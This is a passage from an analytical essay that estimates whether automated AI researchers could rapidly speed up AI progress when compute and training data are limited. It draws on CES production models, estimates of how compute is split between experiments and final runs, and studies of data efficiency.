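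The initial speed-up accounts for much of the one-year result. In the range that Davidson and Houlden use, the chance that the initial speed-up is at least 6-fold is about 60 percent. The chance that it is at least 20-fold, which is needed for ten years of progress in one year, is about 17 percent. Both figures are very close to the full simulation's results. Over a year, the runs that accelerate and the runs that slow down seem to roughly balance. Acceleration matters more over four months, because three years of progress in that time would require an 18-fold speed-up, and the initial jump alone provides that in only about 21 percent of cases.

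The estimate of the initial jump is therefore crucial, and it is mostly informed guesswork. Five researchers in a survey thought this much automation would speed up overall AI progress by a factor of 2 to 20, with an average of 5, which implies a factor of about 10 for software. Other methods gave software speed-ups from 5 to 28 for similar systems. Davidson and Houlden chose a median of 8 to be cautious. A commenter on the discussion site LessWrong, where Forethought's paper also appeared, objected that readers might mistake the model's formality for evidence when so many inputs were guesses by a few employees of AI companies. Davidson and Houlden say they have little confidence in the specific numbers.

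The assumed elasticity matters just as much. At 0.71 with equal weights, the speed ceiling of 5.7 would keep progress in one year slightly below three years' worth, even before accounting for duplicated effort and ideas getting harder to find. Davidson thought an elasticity of one was probably a bit too high when he wrote about an earlier report that also assumed it.

Davidson and Houlden also tried two changes to the model. In the first, the company has to spend part of its software gains on shortening training runs, so that retraining doesn't hold up progress. This left the chances almost unchanged, at 57 and 19 percent. In the second, AI speeds up research gradually over five years before full automation. The chance of ten years of progress in one year rose to 32 percent, but this version also assumes higher returns and more room for improvement.

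In Forethought's note on compute bottlenecks, Davidson gives a separate forecast that allows for a ceiling. He estimates a 10 to 40 percent chance that effective training compute, which combines the number of chips with the efficiency of the algorithms, will grow at least 100,000-fold in less than a year without more hardware. At the recent rate of about tenfold a year, 100,000-fold growth would take about five years.

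A 100,000-fold gain is hard to reach at the lower end of Davidson's range of elasticities. At 0.83, the gain in the worked example is at most 350-fold in a year, or about 2,300-fold if we start from Ho's faster estimate of recent progress, tenfold a year. Reaching 100,000-fold would require much less duplicated effort than λ = 0.6 implies, an elasticity closer to one, or some kind of progress that the equation leaves out.

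### Returns to research when compute is fixed

An elasticity of one removes the ceiling but doesn't guarantee that progress will speed up. In *The software intelligence explosion debate needs experiments* (2025), Ho and Whitfill show how much this depends on the weight of compute. They first estimate the returns to research in computer vision, reinforcement learning and language models, using the number of published papers to measure research effort. Chan and colleagues report that these central estimates range from 1.2 to 1.9. If returns stayed at that level and nothing else limited progress, the pace of AI progress would increase tenfold within about a year and a half.

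Ho and Whitfill also make an estimate from OpenAI's resources since late 2022. They take algorithmic efficiency to have grown about threefold a year, the company's spending on compute about 3.7-fold, and its staff about 2.3-fold. They give compute a weight of two thirds, based on its share of spending. In the continuous growth rates that the formula uses, the calculation is

returns = 1.1 / (2/3 × 1.3 + 1/3 × 0.85) ≈ 0.96

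These estimates apply when labour and compute grow together. If only labour grows, the returns must be multiplied by labour's weight, 1 − α, which is one third. This lowers the estimates from published papers to between 0.4 and 0.63, and the estimate from OpenAI's resources to about 0.32. All are well below 1, so progress would slow as automated researchers improved the software, even without a speed ceiling.

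The lowest compute weight from the spending figures in the previous section is 0.47. With that weight, the estimates from papers would fall to between 0.64 and 1.01, and the top of that range just reaches the threshold.

The estimates of the returns are also very uncertain. Language-model research borrows ideas from other fields, so counting only papers on language misses some of the effort behind it. The calculation for OpenAI leaves out academic research, whose resources have probably grown more slowly. Ho and Whitfill think including it would raise the estimated returns. They also warn that economists designed the growth equation for economies in which inputs grow by a few percent a year, and that it sets no firm limit on how much research can happen at once.

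Davidson and Houlden reach Forethought's median of 1.2 from a similar starting point, an estimate of 1.4 for computer vision. They double it to 2.8 because more efficient training also produces more capable researchers, and raise it to 4 to include improvements made after the main training run. Then they lower it to 3 because experimental compute would stop growing, to 1.7 because researchers would no longer have ever-larger systems to explore, and to 1.2 because returns tend to worsen over time.

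The two cuts for fixed hardware divide the returns by about 2.4, close to the factor of three in Ho and Whitfill's calculation. Most of the disagreement therefore comes from the two upward adjustments, which Ho and Whitfill don't make. The larger one, a doubling for greater capability, is based on small machine-learning experiments, which suggest a factor of about 1.7, and on studies of human productivity, which suggest about 2.5. Without the two upward adjustments, Forethought's median would also be well below 1.

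### If experiments also become cheaper

A CES function describes how inputs combine at one moment. The ideas that researchers accumulate may later make the same inputs more productive, so a cap on speed derived from the function can't by itself show whether the self-improvement loop will fade out. This objection is weaker against Whitfill and Wu, who model the loop over time. But in their main equation, better algorithms increase only the supply of research labour, and each chip contributes as much to experiments as before.

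Davidson disputes that assumption in Forethought's note. If algorithms become twice as efficient, a company can run twice as many experiments on the same chips, as long as the models in those experiments don't have to become more capable. Both inputs to research would then grow, even though the number of chips stayed the same.

To include this, suppose that better algorithms multiply the effective amount of experimental compute by A^a. If a is 0, experiments never get cheaper, and if a is 1, their efficiency improves as fast as that of the automated researchers. At an elasticity of one, the condition for explosive growth becomes

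φ + λ(1 − α + αa) above 1

Nobody has measured a, but in the worked example, raising it from 0 to 1 increases the left-hand side from 1.1 to 1.4. The effect on Ho and Whitfill's figures is larger. With a at 0.5, their estimates from published papers would fall only to between 0.8 and 1.27, and with a at 1 they wouldn't fall at all.

Growth can also keep accelerating when σ is below one if better algorithms let experiments run on less compute. In the CES function, doubling both inputs doubles research effort whatever the elasticity. If better algorithms multiply both effective compute and labour by A, effort is proportional to A, and growth accelerates when φ + λ is above 1. In the worked example, the growth rate would then be four times its starting value when A reached 32, compared with 1.19 times if experiments needed as much compute as before. There would still be a speed ceiling at each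 moment, but it would rise as the software improved.

However, the efficiency of experiments and the efficiency of automated researchers may not improve at the same rate, because experiments mostly involve training models, while automated researchers depend on running them. Forethought cites estimates that the efficiency of training language models has doubled about every 8 months, while the amount of text that a dollar buys from a model of a given quality has doubled about every 3.6 months. Cheaper hardware and lower profit margins explain part of that gap, so the gap doesn't show that experiments improve more slowly, but it is a reason to treat the two efficiencies separately.

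Suppose the efficiency of automated researchers and the efficiency of experiments have the same λ but separate values of φ, both below 1. If labour and compute are complements, whichever efficiency improves more slowly limits both, because both depend on the same research effort. Explosive growth then requires φ + λ to be above 1 for each. If λ is 0.6 and φ is 0.8 for researchers, a φ above 0.4 for experiments would be enough. With a φ of 0.3 for experiments, progress would eventually slow down however quickly the researchers improved.

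Useful experiments may also have to grow along with the largest models. In one version of Whitfill and Wu's model, research depends on the number of near-frontier experiments, those whose size is a substantial fraction of the largest current training runs. If a company's algorithms become twice as efficient, it gets twice as much from its experimental compute, but its largest training runs also become twice as effective. The number of near-frontier experiments stays the same, so better algorithms no longer raise the speed ceiling.

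A company could get around this for a while by keeping its largest models at the same level of capability. Experiments on models at that level would keep getting cheaper, and the company could use the savings to run more automated researchers before it moved on to a stronger model. Whether this would work depends on how much researchers can learn about large models from small experiments. Chan and colleagues conclude that the limited data available rule out a self-sustaining acceleration if the compute needed for experiments grows in proportion to the largest training runs. They also conclude that it is unclear whether the compute needed does grow this way.

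## How far researchers can stretch a fixed stock of compute

A company that can't get more chips can still do more research with the ones it has if it wastes fewer experiments, runs them faster or learns the same things from smaller ones. How much it can gain depends partly on how it uses its chips today.

### Where the compute goes

Denain and Wu estimate that only 9.6 percent of the $5 billion OpenAI spent on research and development compute in 2024 paid for the final training runs of released models. GPT-4.5 probably took most of that share. Epoch AI estimates that the model's final run used 40,000 to 100,000 chips for 90 to 165 days, which comes to roughly $400 million at the middle of those ranges. The rest of the $5 billion paid for test runs of various sizes, synthetic data, basic research and models that OpenAI never released.

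Denain and Wu made the same calculation for two Chinese companies, MiniMax and Z.ai, which disclosed their spending when they listed their shares in Hong Kong in January 2026. Morrison, Smith and Strubell (2026) measured compute use directly in *The Hidden Cost of Thinking* by adding up the chip-hours behind Olmo 3, a family of open models from the Allen Institute for AI.

| Developer | Research and development compute | Share used by final runs | Other compute per unit used by final runs |
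|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, 2024 | $5 billion | 9.6% | 9.4 |
| Z.ai, mid-2024 to mid-2025 | $216 million | 12.3% | 7.1 |
| MiniMax, late 2024 to late 2025 | $141 million | 22.6% | 3.4 |
| Olmo 3 | 8.34 million chip-hours | 17.8% | 4.6 |

The company figures compare spending, so they may overstate how much computation goes into experiments. Denain and Wu point out that chips often sit idle during research while people fix failed jobs or prepare the next run, whereas companies take care to keep them busy during a final run.

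Anthropic's published accounts show how much compute the company keeps for its own use, but they don't separate experiments from final runs. According to Epoch AI, Anthropic spent $2.7 billion running models for customers in 2025, about two thirds of what it spent on research and development compute. Tom's Hardware estimates that in the first half of 2026, at least 66 percent of Anthropic's compute went to training, research and internal use, and at most 27 percent to paying customers.

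The Olmo 3 figures also show that the later stages of training rely more heavily on experiments. Development took 68.5 percent of the compute in pre-training, where a model learns to predict large amounts of text, and more than 91 percent in every later stage. *Olmo 3* (2025), the technical report on the models, explains that the theory behind these stages is less developed, so the team had to run each one several times to find good settings. For an earlier family of models with fewer stages, development took only about half of the total compute.

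Automated researchers also need chips to run, so if the number of chips is fixed, some of the compute they save on experiments will go to running them. OpenAI reported in July 2026 that the share of its research compute used to run coding models for its own staff had grown 100-fold in six months, as Cunningham and colleagues note.

### Ways to save compute

A team can save compute by choosing its experiments better. The final Olmo 3 runs took 1.49 million chip-hours, so a team that knew every correct setting in advance could have built the same models with about 5.6 times less compute. Real researchers could achieve only part of that saving, since they find the correct settings by running experiments, and nobody has measured how large that part is.

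Companies that trail the leaders can also learn from other companies' experiments. Denain and Wu suggest that these companies pick up ideas from publications and rumours, or train on the outputs of stronger models. This would explain why MiniMax spends a larger share of its compute on final runs than OpenAI does, though it wouldn't explain Z.ai's low share. A company at the frontier can't save compute this way, because nobody else has run the experiments it needs yet.

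Researchers can also save compute by stopping bad runs early. Suppose one idea in ten works, and researchers can recognise a failure after a quarter of the planned run. Testing ten ideas then takes the compute of 3.25 full runs instead of 10, so the same chips can test about three times as many ideas. The saving would be smaller if good ideas sometimes start slowly, because researchers would have to let doubtful runs continue or risk discarding good ones. Close attention also helps with runs worth finishing. The final reinforcement learning runs for the largest Olmo 3 reasoning model took about five days, and the team lost at least one of those days to instability.

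Faster code is the easiest saving to measure. According to Whitfill and Wu, Google DeepMind's AI agent AlphaEvolve found improvements that cut language model training time by 1 percent. A company would need about 70 improvements of that size to halve its training time. More recently, OpenAI reported that its model GPT-5.6 Sol had autonomously delivered several efficiency gains as part of a wider effort to get more output from the same hardware. That effort included rewriting kernels, the small programs that control calculations on a chip.

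Researchers can speed up code only until it reaches the chip's maximum speed. Cunningham and colleagues give the example of a kernel that already runs at half that speed, so further work can at most double its speed. Denain and Wu assume that pre-training uses 15 to 35 percent of the chips' maximum speed. If that is right, perfect code would run the same calculations about three to seven times as fast. Any further gain would have to come from algorithms that need fewer calculations.

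There may be more to gain in reinforcement learning, in which a model practises on problems and developers reward its successes. The Olmo 3 team found that the chips updating the model spent about 75 percent of their time waiting for other chips to generate practice answers, even after a lot of engineering work. One change in that work, which kept chips from waiting for the longest answers in a batch, avoided an estimated 54 percent waste.

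AI agents still reach a limit in finding such improvements. METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, tested agents on the NanoGPT speedrun, a public contest to train a small language model as quickly as possible. In results from July 2026 that Cunningham and colleagues describe, human contributors needed about $2,500 worth of labour for each 1 percent gain in speed. The agents found some improvements for less, but their progress nearly stopped after they had spent a few thousand dollars on a run. The test covered a single task that people had already worked on heavily, and the agents' progress curve comes from one run. The Decoder's *METR introduces a new metric* adds that newer models could change the result.

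In an extreme example that Davidson credits to Ryan Greenblatt, labour could in principle replace experiments entirely. A training run is a long series of calculations, which an unlimited number of AI researchers could do in their heads. But these researchers would themselves run on chips, and would use far more compute than the original experiment. Thinking saves a useful amount of compute only when it avoids a much larger amount of calculation.

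### Experiments near the frontier

How far better algorithms relieve a shortage of compute depends on whether the models in experiments have to improve along with the largest ones.

Suppose a company has 900 units of compute for research. Its researchers test ideas on models that take 10 units each, so they can run 90 experiments. If the company's algorithms become twice as efficient, the same models take 5 units each, and the researchers can run 180 experiments with the same compute.

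But the company will probably still use 100 units for its largest run, because it wants a better model. That run is now as effective as one that would previously have taken 200 units. If the test models have to stay at a tenth of the size of the largest run, they have to become more effective too, so each still takes 10 units.

| | Before | After efficiency doubles |
|---|---|---|
| Research compute | 900 | 900 |
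| Compute for the largest run | 100 | 100 |
| Compute the largest run would have needed with the old algorithms | 100 | 200 |
| Experiments at the original capability | 90 | 180 |
| Experiments at a tenth of the largest run | 90 | 90 |

Whitfill and Wu express the number of near-frontier experiments as

E = x × (research compute / training compute)

The ratio is the number of full-size training runs that the research compute could support, which is 9 in the example. Better algorithms and faster code don't change this ratio if the company also uses them for its largest run.

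The factor x is the number of useful experiments researchers can get from the compute of one full-size run. If only a full-size test is informative, x is 1 and the company can run 9 near-frontier experiments. If tests at a thousandth of full size reliably predict full-size results, x is 1,000 and the company can run 9,000 of these smaller tests. Raising x from 100 to 1,000 helps research as much as having ten times as many research chips.

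Some predictions already work across a gap this large. OpenAI predicted some properties of GPT-4 from much smaller models, with x above 1,000. For other questions, as in Ho's example of training a model to reason, x may be close to 1. An average value of x would therefore hide large differences between research projects.

Whitfill and Wu note that a constant x, however large, doesn't affect whether progress becomes explosive. A company with x at 1,000 can do much more research than one with x at 10, but neither can keep increasing its number of near-frontier experiments once its stock of chips stops growing. To escape the bottleneck for good, automated researchers would have to keep getting better at drawing conclusions from small tests, so that x rises as algorithms improve.

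The ratio of research to training compute is also hard to estimate. Whitfill and Wu use one third, based on the reported split between OpenAI's research and training compute in 2024. Denain and Wu's estimate for the same company and year implies a ratio of 9.4, because it counts only the final runs of released models as training. With x at 1,000, OpenAI could have run about 330 near-frontier experiments under the first ratio and 9,400 under the second.

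A company can increase E by making its largest run smaller. OpenAI may have done so in 2025. Epoch AI concluded that GPT-5's final run used less compute than GPT-4.5's, while OpenAI's spending on research and development compute was projected to grow that year from about $5 billion to about $9 billion, which would have left more compute for experiments.

### What small experiments can miss

Sceptics doubt that x is large for the discoveries that matter most. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues, 2025) provides the best evidence for their view. It investigated which inventions had made language models more efficient. An earlier study had estimated that algorithms cut the compute needed for a given level of performance by a factor of 22,000 between 2012 and 2023.

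Gundlach and colleagues started with a small modern Transformer, replaced its components one at a time with older versions or alternatives, and measured how much more compute the model needed to reach the same accuracy in predicting text. Most of the changes made less than a twofold difference. Multiplying the individual gains, including the move from the older LSTM design to the Transformer, gives a 21.7-fold improvement, but the gains overlapped, and the changes together produced only a 7.9-fold improvement. Adding other studies' estimates for innovations they hadn't tested brought the total to about 76-fold, far below 22,000.

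They then trained both designs at a range of sizes, up to about 29 million parameters, the adjustable numbers in a model. The Transformer's advantage grew with scale. The Transformer needed 7.9 times less compute than the LSTM to reach an easy target, and 29 times less to reach a harder one. Extending the trend to the compute used for leading models in 2023 gives a 352-fold advantage for an early Transformer.

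The other gain that grew with scale came from dividing compute better between model size and the amount of training text. This gain was 3.7-fold at the 2023 scale. A further 2.6-fold gain from improvements that work equally well at any scale brings the total to about 3,360-fold. The two scale-dependent changes account for 88 percent of this total on a logarithmic scale. For very small training runs, the gain from all the algorithms together might be only about 20-fold.

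If the next invention like the Transformer also looks modest in small tests, researchers with limited compute might overlook it. Gundlach and colleagues raise the possibility that some algorithms make small models worse and large ones better. A limit on compute would then keep researchers from finding some improvements, as well as from using them.

Extrapolating from small experiments can waste compute. In 2020, researchers at OpenAI recommended putting most of any extra compute into larger models and relatively little into more text. Later work found that they had misjudged the trend, partly because their experiments were too small. Anyone who followed their advice before a team at DeepMind corrected it in 2022 was wasting compute.

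However, the same experiments give some support to the view that small tests are enough. When Gundlach and colleagues reversed four of the improvements made to Transformers since 2017, the older version improved with scale at almost the same rate as the modern one, so a small test would have been a fair guide to those improvements. The Transformer's growing advantage over the LSTM was also visible in models far smaller than GPT-2. A researcher could have noticed this trend by comparing the two designs at several sizes, although a comparison at one small size would have underestimated the Transformer. Planning and interpreting such comparisons is work that more research labour could provide.

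Such a trend is easier to find when you already know which design won. Gundlach and colleagues had years of published advice on how to train Transformers, and they warn that better settings for the LSTM might narrow the gap. They also had to extrapolate their results across a roughly million-fold increase in compute, so an error of 0.1 in the exponent that describes how the advantage grows would change the predicted gain about fourfold. They didn't test improvements in data, or any innovation after 2023.

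Cunningham and colleagues use a simple formula to show what would happen if all algorithmic progress depended on scale:

capability = min(A, T) × T

T is training compute, A is the quality of the algorithms, and min(A, T) is the smaller of the two. If T is 100, raising A from 50 to 100 doubles capability from 5,000 to 10,000. Raising A further has no effect until the company has more compute. Self-improvement on fixed hardware would then stop, even if research labour were unlimited and ideas were easy to find.

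But Cunningham and colleagues suggest another explanation for the findings. Companies expected to have much more compute each year, so they had good reason to look for algorithms that work well at large scale. If the number of chips stopped growing, they would have more reason to look for algorithms that make better use of small runs, as university researchers with little compute already do. The past decade doesn't show how much the leading companies would find, because they have never had to search that way.

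### Did a decade of progress need near-frontier experiments?

In Forethought's note on compute bottlenecks, Davidson makes a historical argument against the sceptics. Over the past ten years, the largest training runs have grown much faster than the world's total supply of AI compute, so the world could run fewer and fewer near-frontier experiments. If such experiments were a bottleneck, algorithmic progress should have slowed, and Davidson says it did not.

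The growth rates that Cunningham and colleagues collected support the claim that training runs grew faster than the supply of chips. Training compute has grown by a factor of 4 to 5 a year since 2010, while the supply of chips has recently grown by a factor of about 3.3 a year. If both rates had held for ten years, the number of near-frontier experiments the world could run would have fallen by a factor of about 7 to 64.

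But Epoch AI estimates that most AI compute probably doesn't go to the leading developers, and OpenAI and Anthropic have been adding compute faster than the world as a whole. According to Epoch AI, OpenAI has committed to spending about $50 billion on compute in 2026, roughly three times as much as in 2025. So the number of near-frontier experiments may have risen inside the leading companies even as it fell worldwide. It did rise at the Allen Institute for AI, where development used about as much compute as the final runs for earlier models, but 4.6 times as much as the final run for Olmo 3.

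Staff at leading AI companies also grew by a factor of 2 to 3 a year between 2023 and 2025, and the extra people could have made up for fewer experiments. We can use the CES function to check how much they would help. Suppose that each year for three years, staff grew 2.5-fold, chips 3.3-fold and the largest training runs 4.5-fold. Research labour would end up 15.6 times as large, and the number of near-frontier experiments would fall to 39 percent of its original level. With equal weights on labour and near-frontier experiments, research effort would change as follows.

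| Elasticity between labour and near-frontier experiments | Research effort after three years, as a multiple of the start |
|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.77 |
| 0.71 | 1.3 |
| 0.83 | 1.8 |
| 1 | 2.5 |

At an elasticity of 0.5, research effort would have fallen despite the hiring, so anyone who thinks the elasticity is that low has to explain why progress continued. At 0.71, effort would still have grown by about a third. Progress in those years is therefore compatible with labour and near-frontier experiments being complements.

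Effort also has to grow just to keep progress steady, because ideas get harder to find. If the returns to research are 3, as in the previous section's worked example, sustaining a threefold annual gain in algorithmic efficiency would have required effort to triple over the three years. Effort grows by less than that at every elasticity in the table, so progress should have slowed, most at the lower elasticities. But the estimates of annual gains are too imprecise to reveal a moderate slowdown. Ho's range for recent years runs from twofold to fiftyfold.

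Gundlach and colleagues' results raise a further problem for Davidson's argument, because measured progress can continue even when researchers discover nothing new. They describe a series of models that use successively more compute but the same algorithm, a mixture-of-experts Transformer, which activates only part of its network for each word. The models' efficiency appears to grow by 63 percent a year when compared with an LSTM, because the Transformer's advantage increases with scale, but it doesn't grow at all when compared with an ordinary Transformer. Some of the decade's apparently steady progress may therefore have come from using more compute on old discoveries.

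Researchers may also have become better at learning from small runs. If x rose as fast as the ratio of research to training compute fell, the number of useful near-frontier experiments would have stayed the same. This would support Davidson's wider case, because researchers would have found a way to make do with less compute. But it would not show whether x can keep rising when research labour grows a thousandfold and the number of chips stays fixed.

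### What AI researchers expect

Eli Lifland and Daniel Kokotajlo, who forecast AI progress, asked eight AI researchers how much faster AI would progress if every researcher at a company were as good as its best one than if everyone were as good as the median employee. The median answer was a factor of 6.

If the eight researchers assumed that compute stayed the same, this is a large effect. With equal weights, an elasticity of 0.71 limits the speed-up from unlimited labour to 5.7 times, slightly less than the speed-up they expect from talent alone. At an elasticity of 0.83, a sixfold speed-up requires 100 times as much research labour, so one top researcher would have to be worth about 100 median ones. At an elasticity of one, the figure is 36. These calculations start from the company of median employees. Such a company would have less effective labour than a real one, and its progress would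 depend less on compute, so equal weights may make the ceiling look too low.

Davidson also argues that talent matters because a smarter researcher may save more compute than several average ones. For example, one very good researcher might see why an experiment would fail when a hundred average researchers might all propose it. Most economic estimates of the elasticity describe what happens when a business hires more workers of the same kind, but automated researchers might also become smarter and think faster.

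Guesses about unlimited labour are even less certain. Davidson's view that a speed ceiling below 10 is implausible draws on conversations with AI researchers, but the note doesn't give the number of researchers or their individual answers. Davidson and Houlden used a survey about full automation with only five respondents, whose answers ranged from 2 to 20.

Such small surveys should be treated with caution. METR (2026) criticised Anthropic for relying on a staff survey in a risk report, citing its small sample, its coarse questions and the way it framed them. METR's earlier research had also found that people struggle to answer such questions accurately. Even when people judge their current work, their estimates can differ widely from measured progress. In October 2026, Anthropic employees estimated in informal polls that its latest model made them up to 12 times as fast, while METR found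 that the company's progress had roughly doubled in speed (Infobae, *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA*, 2026). The two numbers measure different things, since a faster employee may still have to wait for experiments.

Cunningham and colleagues propose asking research managers how much more progress they would make with twice the researchers, twice the compute, or twice both. The answers would help show how much weight to give each input, but they would be of little use for estimating the elasticity, because doubling the number of researchers has nearly the same effect whether the elasticity is 0.71 or one. Asking about 100 times as many researchers would clearly distinguish the two cases, but no manager has ever experienced such an increase.

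## Data as the scarce input

A company with plenty of chips and unlimited automated researchers would still need data to train its models. AI systems can now produce some kinds of training data in bulk, but others still depend on human experts or on waiting for real-world outcomes.

### Where training data comes from

Most pre-training text for language models comes from the public internet. Oderinwale and Kazlauskas (2025), in *The Economics of AI Training Data*, describe a "data wall" at around 15 trillion tokens of public text, where a token is a word or part of a word. According to Chan and colleagues, the supply is on track to grow too slowly after 2028 to support even the current rate of progress. Far more data sits in private databases and behind login pages, and AI companies have begun to pay for it. OpenAI's deal with the publisher News Corp is worth more than $250 million over five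 years, and Google pays Reddit about $60 million a year for its users' posts. Automated researchers can clean and filter this text, but they can't increase the amount that people have written.

For reinforcement learning, developers need tasks, a way to score the results, and often an environment, a simulated setting for the model to act in. *Most Algorithmic Progress is Data Progress* (2025), by AI researcher Beren Millidge, describes environments that copy websites such as Airbnb almost pixel for pixel. AI systems can write much of the code for these, but the number of skilled people still limits the supply. Peter McIntyre runs Trajectory Labs, which builds environments for several leading AI companies. He says in *A data bottleneck could slow the superintelligence race*, published by the news site Transformer, that his company needs experts at attacking AI systems to train models to resist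 malicious instructions hidden in web pages or documents, and that a limited number are available to hire.

Some qualities, such as whether advice is sensible, have no automatic test. Companies pay people to compare or grade a model's answers, then train the model towards the answers the graders prefer. AI systems can grade answers much more cheaply, but somebody has to check that the AI's grades match human judgement.

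Feedback from real use includes users' corrections, the results of laboratory experiments and how well a business does after following a model's advice. Some of it arrives automatically once people use a product, but no amount of reasoning can speed up feedback that depends on a ten-year outcome. Cunningham and colleagues include feedback from real use in a wider loop, in which better AI makes the economy grow, a larger economy generates more data, and the data improves AI. They expect such loops to be slower than loops that involve only software.

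### The CES function with data

We can put data in place of compute in the CES function. If D is the supply of useful data as a multiple of today's, the speed of research is

Y = (αD^ρ + (1 − α)L^ρ)^(1/ρ)

where α is now the weight on data. This version leaves out compute, so it assumes that chips don't run short. If data is fixed and the elasticity is below one, the ceiling is the same as for fixed compute, or 5.7 at an elasticity of 0.71 with equal weights.

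Any number of researchers can use the same dataset, whereas two experiments can't use the same hour of chip time. When the supply of data is fixed, everyone therefore has access to all of it, but there is no new data to learn from.

Suppose research labour grows a thousandfold at an elasticity of 0.71. With fixed data, research goes about 4.9 times as fast, just as it does with fixed compute. If the automated researchers also produce enough data to increase the supply tenfold, the speed is

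(0.5 × 10^(−0.4) + 0.5 × 1,000^(−0.4))^(−2.5) ≈ 39

The next table gives the speed for other amounts of data, always with a thousand times today's labour.

| Data, as a multiple of today's | Speed at σ = 0.71 | Speed at σ = 0.83 | Speed at σ = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4.9 | 10 | 32 |
| 2 | 9.3 | 18 | 45 |
| 10 | 39 | 60 | 100 |
| 100 | 245 | 277 | 316 |

Increasing data tenfold at an elasticity of 0.71 speeds up research more than raising the elasticity to 1 with data fixed. A forecast therefore depends as much on how fast automated researchers can produce data as on the elasticity.

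Making data takes labour away from other research, but this slows research only slightly when labour is so plentiful. If half of the researchers in the example only produced data, the speed would fall only from 39 to 35. Research speed would also have no permanent ceiling if data kept growing with labour. For example, if every thousandfold increase in labour brought a tenfold increase in data, a million times today's labour would make research about 530 times as fast.

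The outlook is worse if automated researchers can produce only some of the data they need. Suppose useful data is itself a CES combination of two kinds, with equal weights and an elasticity of 0.71. Suppose also that automated researchers can produce unlimited amounts of one kind, such as maths problems, but no more of the other, such as clinical trial results. The supply of useful data then can't exceed 5.7 times today's, and the speed of research can't exceed 32 times today's.

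Equal weights may also overstate or understate the importance of data. Transformer reports that AI companies spend billions of dollars a year on outside data and tens of billions on compute, and that by some guesses about 20 percent of the compute goes into generating data. If data had a weight of 0.2, the ceiling at an elasticity of 0.71 would be 56. But budgets are an especially poor guide to how much companies would lose without their data, because they collected much of their text from the web for free.

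### Getting more from the same text

Companies can also train on the same text more than once. Muennighoff and colleagues found that up to four passes over a dataset were nearly as good as fresh text, according to *Rethinking Pre-pretraining* (2026). After that, extra passes added less and less. In ordinary training, a model eventually starts to memorise its text and gets worse at predicting other text.

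Better training methods can delay a data shortage. *Pre-training under infinite compute* (2025) estimated how good a model trained on 200 million tokens could become with unlimited compute. The best approach combined repeated passes over the data, larger models, stronger penalties against memorisation, and ensembles, which pool the predictions of several separately trained models. It needed 5.17 times less data than the standard approach. In further training on mathematical text, the methods made data 17.5 times as effective.

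Two later projects also got more out of limited data. In qlabs.sh's *NanoGPT Slowrun* (2026), an ensemble trained on 100 million tokens matched a standard model trained on a billion. In *Demystifying Training-Time Augmentation for Data-Constrained Language Model Pretraining*, Chen, Zhang and colleagues (2026) hid words during training, replaced them at random or had the model predict from right to left. With these changes, models could train productively for hundreds of passes over the same data.

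In these cases research and compute made up for missing data. A method that makes every token ten times as useful has the same effect in the CES function as ten times the data, so it would raise the speed in our example from 4.9 to 39. But the 5.17-fold saving already assumes unlimited compute, so a larger saving would require another new method. The experiments also used only 200 million tokens, about 1/75,000 of public internet text, and the claim that the saving persists with more data is an extrapolation.

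### How much progress has come from better data

Estimates of algorithmic efficiency usually include the effect of better data. *Algorithmic progress in language models* (Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues, 2024) was an early attempt to separate the sources of progress, using published results from more than 200 language models. Gundlach and colleagues later examined the 22,000-fold estimate that came from this study.

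In one study, most of the improvement between a model from 2012 and GPT-3 came from using larger models and more data. Learning more from a given amount of data contributed 16.8 percent, and getting more from a given model size contributed 2.1 percent. Cunningham and colleagues cite the study to argue that data won't become a bottleneck, since better algorithms have mostly reduced the need for it. However, the method couldn't distinguish between algorithms that learn more from each page and datasets with better pages. In his article for Epoch AI, Anson Ho now calls the split weak evidence because small changes to the statistical procedure sometimes reversed it.

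Millidge thinks that better training data explains most of the gain in model performance. Qwen3, a Chinese model from 2025, has nearly the same design and training method as Meta's Llama 2 from 2023, but performs far better. Millidge attributes this almost entirely to a larger dataset that matches the skills developers test, including large amounts of synthetic maths and code. Millidge admits that this argument is based on experience in the field, and suggests testing it by training old and new model designs on both old and new data.

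*Pretraining progress is mostly data*, published on the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel's website, reports an experiment that combined seven model recipes from 2019 to 2025 with seven public datasets from the same years. It compared how much compute the combinations needed to reach a given score on ten fairly easy sets of questions. Switching from the 2019 data to the 2025 data reduced the compute needed by a factor of 12, while the same change in recipes reduced it by a factor of 3.7. On a logarithmic scale, data accounts for about two thirds of the two gains combined.

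The split is rough. Changing both together improved efficiency by about 57 percent a year, or 15-fold over the six years, well short of the 44-fold gain from multiplying the separate gains of 12 and 3.7. The models were also very small, and because a small model can store only a limited amount, careful selection of its text matters more than it would for a large one. Many improvements in model design also make very large training runs possible, and that benefit wouldn't show up in small runs.

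Ho and Whitfill wrote that they might become less confident in a self-sustaining acceleration if most software progress turned out to come from better data. This makes sense if better data depends on human experts or a limited stock of text. The newer datasets in the experiment were mostly better selections from the same web crawl, and the gains from selection are limited. Cunningham and colleagues similarly think that filtering pre-training text looks like a one-time boost, though they expect that AI could help supply data for later stages of training.

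The same result can support the opposite conclusion. *Pretraining progress is mostly data* credits Ryan Greenblatt with observing that much past work on datasets was trial and error. A team changed the data, trained a model and compared the scores, as in the earlier example of filtering web pages. Automated researchers could do much of this work. Ho thinks better reinforcement learning environments alone could drive a self-sustaining acceleration, since gains from data may depend less on the size of training runs. Whether the next gains will come from work that AI can do therefore matters more than data's share of past progress.

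### Why checkable answers matter

A company can turn compute into data if it can easily recognise a correct answer. Suppose a model solves a hard maths problem only once in a hundred attempts. If it makes a hundred attempts and a program checks them all, the company gets on average one correct solution to train on, and the failed attempts use up only compute.

Suppose a company uses compute to generate business plans as training data, with about a hundred bad plans for every good one. If its grader catches nine out of ten bad plans, about ten would pass along with each good one, and the company would train its model mostly on bad plans. More compute would produce more good and bad plans without raising the share of good ones.

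According to Chan and colleagues, recent progress in maths and coding has relied on models that generate their own attempts and learn from whether they succeed. Success is even clearer in games, where the rules determine the result. AlphaZero, a DeepMind system that learned by playing against itself, mastered chess in four hours of training. In biology, models may have to learn from experiments that are slower and more expensive, with less clear results. *Recursive Self-Improvement in AI* (2026), a survey of the research, describes evidence that models get worse if they train on their own output with no outside signal.

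A model can still learn from another model's output without a checker. In distillation, developers train a smaller model to imitate a larger one. Epoch AI gives the example of DistilBERT, which kept 97 percent of the original model's capabilities with 3 percent of its training compute. Distillation helps a company make cheap models or catch up with a competitor. But the larger model must already have the skills, so distillation alone doesn't extend what the best models can do.

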